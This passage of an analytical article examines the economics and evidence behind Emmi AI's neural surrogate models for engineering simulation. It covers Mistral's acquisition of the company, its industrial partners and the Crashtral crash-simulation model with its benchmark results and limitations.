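The manufacturer has to evaluate about 485 new designs before it saves compute compared with running the solver on each one.

The price of a simulation barely affects this result. If the solver becomes ten times cheaper, so do the training data, but each avoided simulation saves only a tenth as much. Training costs stay small even with more data. AB-UPT's developers told Elrefaie and colleagues that training it for CarBench took about 5 hours and 40 minutes on one GPU, although that dataset has more than ten times as many cars.

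Mistral and SIMCON recommend checking designs with the solver. If engineers check one design in ten, the average saving per design falls to 90% of a simulation, and the break-even point rises from 484 to about 538 designs.

Comparing 30 versions of a bumper will never save as many simulations as it takes to train the model, but an optimisation program that tries thousands of shapes will, provided they stay close enough to the training cars for the predictions to be reliable. A new vehicle family may require new simulations, though not always a full set. General Motors needed only 20 to reach an accuracy suited to early design.

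Timing matters as well as compute. The training simulations can run in parallel before design work starts. Once the model is trained, an engineer gets an answer during a meeting instead of two days later, and a manufacturer may well pay extra for that.

### Data that a company already has

Large manufacturers often have thousands of old simulations, and the cost of those is already spent. If N₀ of the N simulations come from the archive, the condition becomes

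K > ((N − N₀)C + T) / (C − c)

If half of the 484 simulations are already in the archive, the break-even point falls to about 242 designs. If all of them are, the only remaining cost is $56 for training, and avoiding one simulation saves many times that amount.

Manufacturers run between 50,000 and 100,000 crash simulations for a new car, according to Advantage Austria. Even a training set of several thousand is a small share of the simulations they already run. This is the best economic argument for Emmi's approach, and it is stronger for large companies than for small ones.

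Old data can be hard to use, however. Engineers change meshes, turbulence models and boundary conditions from one project to the next. Ashton and colleagues point out that a network can't infer most of these settings, so someone has to supply them with each simulation. Companies may also have kept only the drag and lift values and deleted the much larger pressure and velocity fields. Archives also contain the designs that engineers thought worth trying at the time, which may not resemble the next product.

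In injection moulding, the time spent on training simulations can be spread across many customers. At 30 to 60 minutes each, the million training simulations that Emmi AI reports for NeuralMould would take between 500,000 and a million hours. No single mould maker could save that much time by using the model, but SIMCON has thousands of customers. If 2,000 of them used it, each would have to test about 500 designs to make up for the training simulations, much as in the DrivAerML example. The real number could be far lower, because SIMCON has sold simulation software for more than 30 years and some of the training data may already have existed.

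### What a general model would cost

On its homepage, Emmi describes its models as "pre-trained engineering intelligence" that can replace solvers and work everywhere. Brandstetter was much more cautious in a paper he wrote in November 2025 with Neil Ashton of Nvidia and Siddhartha Mishra of ETH Zurich. *Fluid Intelligence* says the best surrogates approach the accuracy of solvers for specific uses, but whether they generalise "remains a key question". Most studies relevant to industry had trained models on a small dataset for one use and one solver setup.

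Industrial work is far more varied. An aircraft maker, for example, needs results for every combination of speed, angle and control setting that a plane may encounter, which can mean hundreds or thousands of conditions for one shape. Ashton and colleagues therefore estimate what it would take to build a foundation model for fluid flow in general. They assume that the network's error, measured against the solver, follows a scaling law:

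error ≈ A/M^α + B/N^β

M is the number of weights in the network, N is the number of training simulations, and A and B are constants. The paper uses α = 0.24 and β = 0.43. With these values, halving the error from limited data takes about five times as many simulations, and halving the error from limited network size takes about 18 times as many weights.

The table shows the paper's estimates for three model sizes. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula for each, assuming that a simulation costs about $52, as in the paper, and that the cost of a prediction is negligible.

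| Training simulations | Cost of simulations | Cost of training | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $10.3 million | $0.4 million | About 208,000 designs |
| 1 million | $51.8 million | $35.5 million | About 1.7 million designs |
| 2 million | $103.7 million | $295 million | About 7.7 million designs |

For the smallest model, simulations make up 96% of the cost, as they do for today's surrogates. For the largest, training costs nearly three times as much as the simulations, so T is no longer negligible. From a separate count of shapes and flow conditions, the paper estimates that covering the whole field would take about 2.25 million simulations, close to the largest size in the table. No single manufacturer is likely to test 7.7 million designs, so a general model would make sense only for a supplier that sold it to many companies.

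These estimates could easily be off by a large factor. The exponents come from Poseidon, a model for simpler flow problems on regular grids, and Ashton and colleagues say researchers still have to measure them for industrial CFD. Ashton and colleagues also assume that a network needs a fifth as many simulations if it learns from snapshots of the moving flow instead of the average flow.

Emmi's estimate for DrivAerML is nearly 40 times the assumed $52 per simulation. At $2,000 each, the 200,000 simulations for the smallest model would cost $400 million. The plan therefore depends on very efficient GPU solvers, which the paper calls on the field to develop. Ashton's employer, Nvidia, sells GPUs and would benefit from such solvers, though this doesn't affect the argument.

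The paper leaves open whether smaller models for one kind of problem might be the better choice. Emmi's published work suggests they might be, as it uses separate models for cars, wings and plastic parts. The researchers also call the cost of generating data a large barrier. This is hard to reconcile with the claim on Emmi's *About us* page that its reference models "eliminate the need for costly data generation". A reference model can spare a customer that cost, but someone still has to pay for generating the data.

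### Customers before the sale

SIMCON is the only company that Emmi publicly named as a partner for a finished product, and SIMCON also named Emmi. The product, the Cadmould AI Solver, is the closest Emmi came to industrial use before the sale. But at its launch SIMCON invited manufacturers to test the network on their own parts and report back, so it was still looking for evidence that would convince cautious buyers. The mould maker Richter Werkzeugbau supplied the shape of a part for Emmi's demo, but that doesn't mean it was a customer.

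Emmi AI doesn't name the customers behind its other claims. It says it was "powering Fortune 500 engineering teams", and on its press page it says its technology already helped leading European industrial groups "significantly reduce design cycles". Industrial customers often insist on secrecy, so these claims may well be true. But Emmi gives no figure for the reduction, and a paid trial with one team would be enough to justify the Fortune 500 wording.

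The General Motors study is better evidence of industry interest than an unnamed client, because the company's researchers published what worked and what failed. However, they used a published design, and the study doesn't show that General Motors bought anything from Emmi or used the model to develop a car.

### The partners Mistral announced

On 28 May 2026, nine days after Emmi announced its sale, Mistral launched a product line called Mistral for Industrial Engineering at its first annual conference in Paris. The line combines physics models with language models, robotics and engineering services. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) presents Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners. A post from the day before also lists Safran, which makes aircraft engines, and Siemens Energy.

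| Partner | What Mistral or the partner describes | Stage | Emmi's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | AI from initial design to onboard systems | Early work and plans | Likely, but no project named |
| BMW | Models trained on crash simulation data | Project with stated aims | Not mentioned |
| ASML | Part design, surrogates and control loops | Work has started | Likely, but not named |
| Safran | No specific project | Named as a partner only | Unknown |
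| Siemens Energy | No specific project | Named as a partner only | Unknown |

None of these announcements contains a measured result for a neural surrogate. Emmi's team had only just joined Mistral or was about to, so there could hardly have been results from its work there. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* calls the named companies "launch deployments" and adds the French utility EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM to the list. "Launch partners" would be a safer description, since the same article reports that Mistral disclosed no contract values, revenue targets or scope of deployment, and that it is unclear whether the product will replace the customers' own AI programmes or run beside them as a pilot.

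BMW's project is the most specific. Fischer writes in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation* that the company runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week and has built up more than a petabyte of results. An archive like this changes the break-even calculation. At 2,000 runs a week, BMW produces 484 simulations in less than two days. Keeping a petabyte would cost about $120,000 a year at the storage price in *Fluid Intelligence*, far less than producing the data again.

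However, BMW doesn't mention Emmi, and the model it wants may not be a neural surrogate. Mistral describes the goal as "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data", which suggests something like a language model that helps engineers interpret crash results, rather than a network that predicts how each part of the car deforms. Mistral also leaves BMW off the list of partners in its post on physics AI, which includes the other four. BMW calls the project a first step, and it could later include surrogates. The stated aims are better quality, accuracy and speed, with no target figures.

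ASML's project is a closer match for Emmi's skills, because Mistral mentions surrogate models. ASML "has started working" with Mistral to demonstrate that such AI can create value in chip machinery, so this had not yet been shown. The news site Parameter reports that the existing partnership had cut some of ASML's diagnostic procedures from several hours to eight minutes. Parameter is a weak source, and even if the figure is right, it measures diagnosis rather than simulation, and the work was done before Emmi's team arrived.

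Mistral says it is "implementing advanced AI" for Airbus and that the partnership will expand across commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space. Emmi's work on wings would be useful there. The Next Web describes Airbus as a customer for the simulation part of the product, but Mistral gives no example of an aircraft component designed with it.

Siemens Energy shows why a company's name on a list is weak evidence that it depends on Emmi. It already had neural surrogates for power grid equipment, including switchgear and the insulated bushings that carry current into a transformer. Nvidia says Siemens Energy built them with PhysicsNeMo, Nvidia's open-source framework. The company sees a use for this kind of model but can get one without Emmi.

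## The crash simulation model built at Mistral after the sale

On 3 December 2026, just over six months after the sale, Mistral presented its first physics foundation model. Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, predicts how a whole vehicle deforms when it hits a wall head-on. The model is the best evidence so far of what Emmi's team could do with Mistral's resources, but it is only an early preview. Schock (2026) points out in *Mistral Crashtral* that nobody has independently measured its accuracy.

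### The people behind it

Brandstetter is the clearest link between Emmi and Crashtral. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, gives his title as Vice President of AI for Engineering, while Invest in Austria had reported it as "AI for Science" in May. The model's other spokesman, Neil Ashton, is Mistral's Vice President of Computational Engineering and did not come from Emmi. He worked at Nvidia when he and Brandstetter wrote *Fluid Intelligence*, which estimated the cost of a general model for fluid flow. Crashtral takes a similar approach to crashes, with one large network trained on several vehicles.

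More than 30 people came to Mistral from Emmi, and many of them probably worked on Crashtral. Nvidia supplied the training infrastructure.

### Why a crash is harder to predict than steady airflow

AB-UPT predicts one average flow around a car that keeps its shape. In a crash, the car changes shape, and each stage depends on the one before. A car that hits a wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph) and slows evenly as it crushes by 60 cm stops in about 77 milliseconds, at a deceleration of about 21 g.

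During a crash, parts that were far apart collide. The radiator may hit the engine, which then pushes against the wall in front of the passengers. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) points out that the mesh of the undamaged car does not fully describe such contacts, because the distances between parts keep changing. Forces also travel a long way through the structure, such as from the bumper along the beams beside the engine and into the floor.

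Folding makes the result sensitive to small changes. A steel beam under compression shortens slightly and then suddenly buckles. A slight difference in thickness can move the first fold, which changes where the next ones form. Two nearly identical cars can therefore crumple differently, and a network has to predict that large difference from a small change in the design. Fracture has a similar effect, because a torn weld stops carrying load and the force shifts to the parts around it.

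A network can predict these events step by step, using each result as its next input. NeuralDEM and GyroSwin work this way, and their errors can build up. Crashtral instead takes a time as one of its inputs and predicts the car's state at that moment in a single pass. Its prediction for 60 milliseconds does not rely on the one for 55, so errors do not accumulate. However, separate predictions may be inconsistent with each other. For example, the accumulated permanent strain in a panel could appear to fall between two moments, which cannot happen in real metal.

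### From a million elements to ten thousand tokens

Crashtral uses a new transformer design called Armadillo. The network receives the vehicle's finite element mesh, a list of its parts and joints, the impact speed and the requested time. It then divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*. A mesh of about a million elements becomes about 10,000 tokens. Attention among all the tokens requires about 100 million scores per layer, compared with a trillion if each element were a token.

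The program measures distance along the metal when it forms the patches. This matters for the many hollow beams and double panels in car bodies, where two sheets may be a centimetre apart in a straight line but connect only at a distant seam. Such sheets can move very differently in a crash. AB-UPT's geometry encoder pools all points within a fixed radius, so it could mix points from both sheets.

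Parts and joints also have their own tokens. Patch and part tokens exchange information across the whole vehicle, so the network can learn that a bumper will eventually affect the floor. The tokens for welds, bolts and adhesives exchange information with the patches those joints hold together.

The network then predicts movement from coarse to fine:

displacement of a node = motion of its part + correction for its patch + correction for the node

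A point on a front beam might move 400 mm because the whole beam moves, another 35 mm because its patch bends, and 2 mm through its own correction. The first term covers only rigid motion, which shifts and turns the part without changing its shape. The second can also curve a patch. A few numbers per part therefore describe most of the movement, and the corrections for individual nodes can stay small.

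A separate decoder predicts the plastic strain and the von Mises stress in each element of deformable sheet metal. Plastic strain measures how far the metal has stretched permanently. Von Mises stress combines the stresses in different directions into one number, which engineers compare with the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. For a thin sheet, it is

σ = √(σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂²)

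where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and smallest stresses within the sheet. If they are 300 and 100 megapascals, the result is about 265. Neither output directly shows where the metal tears, but an engineer can look for places where the strain exceeds what the material can take.

| | AB-UPT on DrivAerML | Crashtral |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Points on the surface and in the air | Full mesh with parts and joints |
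| What exchanges information | Randomly chosen points | Patches, parts and joints |
| Output | Average flow | State at any requested moment |
| Training simulations | 400 | 39,824 |
| Basic vehicle designs | 1 | 8 |

Crashtral and AB-UPT, the design Mistral acquired, both do most of their computation on a small set of tokens and then decode the details, but their specific components differ. Crashtral is therefore better evidence for the team's ability to design a network for a new problem than for the value of AB-UPT. Crashtral needs a finished mesh, so engineers can skip the solver run but still have to do the meshing.

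### What the training data cost

The researchers simulated 55,049 crashes of ten vehicles with OpenRadioss, an open-source solver. They used public vehicle models from NHTSA, a US road safety agency, and CCSA, an American crash research centre, rather than BMW's archive of crash results. Pre-training used 39,824 simulations of eight vehicles, about 5,000 per vehicle.

Faisal (2026) writes in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* that the research paper describes this as the largest crash dataset reported to date. For comparison, Luminary Cloud trained its earlier crash model on 5,000 simulations of one car, a 2010 Toyota Yaris, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*.

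Generating the data took about 12 million core-hours, or about 218 per simulation, compared with about 61,000 for a typical DrivAerML run. Emmi estimates that such a run costs $2,000. At the same price per core-hour, all the crash simulations would have cost about $390,000, which Emmi could have paid from its €15 million seed round. Mistral's resources probably mattered more for training networks with up to 1.5 billion weights and competing designs of similar sizes.

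The simulations took little compute partly because the meshes were fairly coarse. The pre-training meshes had between 0.7 and 2.7 million nodes, while Mistral says production vehicles need more than 20 million. A solver run at that level of detail can take up to 24 hours.

### Results on a single vehicle

The researchers first compared Armadillo with seven other model designs on one pickup truck. Of those seven, SMART predicted displacement most accurately. It appears to be the University of Stuttgart's model, which its developers had also compared with AB-UPT. The table gives the displacement errors in millimetres.

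| Network size | Armadillo | SMART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million weights | 7.80 | 9.22 | 15% |
| 358 million weights | 7.33 | 8.81 | 17% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 7.11 | 8.48 | 16% |

Even the smallest Armadillo was more accurate than the largest SMART, so design mattered more than size on this vehicle. The difference was greater for bending, where Armadillo's error was 0.71°, compared with 2.83° for SMART and 0.92° for CrashSolver, a network built for crash simulation. A model can evidently predict a car's general movement fairly accurately but still predict poorly how its metal folds.

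Engineers also need to know how the crash would affect the occupants. One measure is the occupant load criterion (OLC), which is calculated from how the car slows down. It assumes that an idealised occupant moves forward freely for 65 mm relative to the car, and that the restraints then slow the occupant evenly to the car's speed over another 235 mm. The OLC is the occupant's deceleration during that second phase. For the car that stops evenly over 60 cm, the OLC is about 25 g, which is higher than the car's own 21 g because the occupant starts slowing down later.

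Schock reports these errors from Mistral's test on 873 pickup crashes:

| Measure | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| OLC | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration | 5.65% | 7.37% |
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |

Crashtral's lead in OLC has little practical value, because at 25 g the difference between errors of 0.70% and 0.82% is only 0.03 g. OLC is also fairly easy to predict. It depends on the car's speed over a longer period, so brief errors in the deceleration can cancel out, as local errors do in drag. Peak deceleration is a stricter test. Crashtral's error there is eight times as large, but its lead over SMART is greater.

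On a different set of 128 crashes kept out of training, Razzaq reports a mean OLC error of 0.56 g and an R² of 0.96. At 25 g, that error would be about 2%, roughly three times the figure for the pickup. The model can still separate clearly safer designs from worse ones, but an engineer could not rely on it to compare two versions that differ by half a g.

### One model for eight vehicles

In the main experiment, the researchers tested whether one network could learn from several vehicles at once. They trained a general model on all eight vehicles and compared it with eight specialist models, each trained on one. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* that the general model with 1.5 billion weights did better for the same compute budget.

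This is a stronger result than beating SMART, because a specialist has the advantage of learning only one structure. The general model must have learned something useful from the other vehicles, which is plausible because most cars use similar steel beams that fold in similar ways. But Razzaq notes that the result depends on scale, so a company that trained a much smaller general model should not expect the same benefit.

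Mistral also reports that accuracy improved steadily with more data and larger models, similar to the scaling laws of language models. On the single pickup, however, going from 29 million to 1.5 billion weights, a factor of about 52, lowered the displacement error by only 9%. With the exponent that *Fluid Intelligence* had assumed for fluid flow, the same increase would have cut the part of the error caused by limited network size by about 61%. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a larger network cannot remove errors caused by limited data, and data from one vehicle may not be varied enough for a large network to benefit. But they do suggest that larger networks are worthwhile mainly when the training data cover many vehicles.

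### New vehicles and finer meshes

Mistral says Crashtral "generalizes crash physics across vehicles", but without further training, its displacement error on an unfamiliar pickup was 106.2 mm. That is far too large when engineers need to know how much space remains around a driver's legs. After fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new pickup, the error fell to 16.9 mm, which is useful but still more than twice the error in the single-vehicle test.

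Although there were forty thousand simulations, the network learned from only eight basic structures. Thousands of variants of the same car can teach it what happens when a beam gets thicker, but not how a different arrangement of beams behaves. O'Shei thinks the real test will be whether the predictions stay accurate for unusual crumple zones and new composite materials.

The better claim is that Crashtral needs fewer new simulations than a network trained from scratch. For an unfamiliar truck, it reached a target accuracy with 44 simulations, while the best single-vehicle model needed 108. DEVELOP3D reports that a typical simulation of this test takes 10 to 12 hours, so running 64 fewer would save about 640 to 770 hours of solver time. That would help a small manufacturer but would hardly be noticeable at BMW, which runs thousands of virtual crashes a week.

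The saving was much larger for detailed meshes. Faisal reports that the researchers fine-tuned Crashtral on meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training. It reached a relative error of about 3% and needed 18 times fewer simulations than a network trained from scratch. Since detailed simulations also take the most computing power, this is probably the most valuable result for industry. It suggests that a supplier can teach a network the basics with coarse simulations and use the customer's detailed ones only to teach it the detail. Emmi had found something similar in February 2025, when a network trained first on RANS simulations needed fewer of the more accurate airflow simulations.

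### How much time engineers could save

Mistral promises predictions in seconds. For a mesh of 20 million nodes, predicting one moment of the crash takes 9 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. A 100-millisecond crash, viewed every 5 milliseconds, has 21 moments and would take just over three minutes. Several GPUs could share the work because each prediction is independent. Even on one GPU, this is far faster than a solver run of many hours, though times on GPUs and ordinary processors are not directly comparable.

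A single H200 GPU can fine-tune the medium-sized model on a mesh of 30 million nodes, and four can handle 60 million.

Brandstetter's estimate of the benefit to car makers is too optimistic. He told Dotson that they spend about 30% of the time between initial design and production on crash simulations, and that faster predictions could shorten development from three years to two. But 30% of three years is less than 11 months, so even eliminating that time entirely would not save a year unless other work sped up as well. And engineers would still run the solver on the most promising designs, as Ashton acknowledges.

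### What Crashtral does not cover

In every simulation in the dataset, the full width of the vehicle's front hits a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. The network accepts impact speed as an input, but it could not learn the effect of changing the speed from data that contain only one. Mistral plans to add side and rear collisions in later versions.

The published errors all compare Crashtral with OpenRadioss, so they don't show how closely it would match a physical crash. Each physical test uses up a prototype, so few measurements are available for comparison. Mistral does not present the model as a replacement for physical tests or conventional simulation.

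Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can use an online demo to modify a vehicle and to compare selected predictions with the solver's results, but they cannot run the model on their own designs. The release will let researchers repeat the tests and let manufacturers fine-tune the model on their own computers without giving Mistral their data.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends beyond cars. Brandstetter cautioned that it may be difficult to use one model across many engineering fields, and Dotson gives semiconductor design and aerospace as examples where a crash model may not fit. Brandstetter was less cautious earlier, saying that Emmi's approaches needed "minimal structural intervention" to work in new fields. He was then describing methods rather than a trained model, but Armadillo's patches, joints and decoders are substantial changes,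 which supports the more cautious view.

### The trial at Stellantis

Stellantis, a Mistral customer since before the launch, is testing Crashtral against its own crash data. This matters more than another test on public vehicles because Stellantis can see whether the model works on current designs at the level of detail its engineers use. Neither company has published results, and Mistral says customers and partners are "starting to evaluate" the model.

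A useful result would include the model's error on a Stellantis vehicle after fine-tuning and the number of simulations the fine-tuning required. Comparing the model's predictions with a physical crash of the same vehicle would be even more useful.

Two Indian companies are at a similar or earlier stage. Tata Consultancy Services is looking into feasibility studies for crash engineering, and the car maker Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration.

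### Munich and the work with Nvidia

Mistral has also expanded its physics research beyond Linz, opening a hub in Munich on 28 September 2026 with research teams for physics AI and industrial AI. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) says the company is working there with BMW on crash simulation and with Siemens Energy on industrial AI. The announcement does not mention Linz, which Mistral had promised to make an official office. Some of the growth that Austrian officials hoped for may take place in Bavaria, closer to BMW, though the omission does not mean that Linz is losing staff.

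The hub and its partner, the Technical University of Munich, want to combine live sensor data from the university's wind tunnel with CFD results to predict a car's aerodynamics in real time. The measurements could help correct the errors that Emmi's earlier car models copied from their solvers, at least for the cars and conditions that the researchers test.

In October, Mistral announced that it would work with Nvidia to develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models. The two companies also want to test whether AI agents can operate engineering software correctly, how long they take and how much computing they use. Shared tests would make it easier to compare Crashtral with its competitors. But Mistral would help set the tests for its own models, and Nvidia sells the hardware those models run on. The benchmarks will be more convincing if outside researchers choose the test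 cases and keep the answers hidden from developers.
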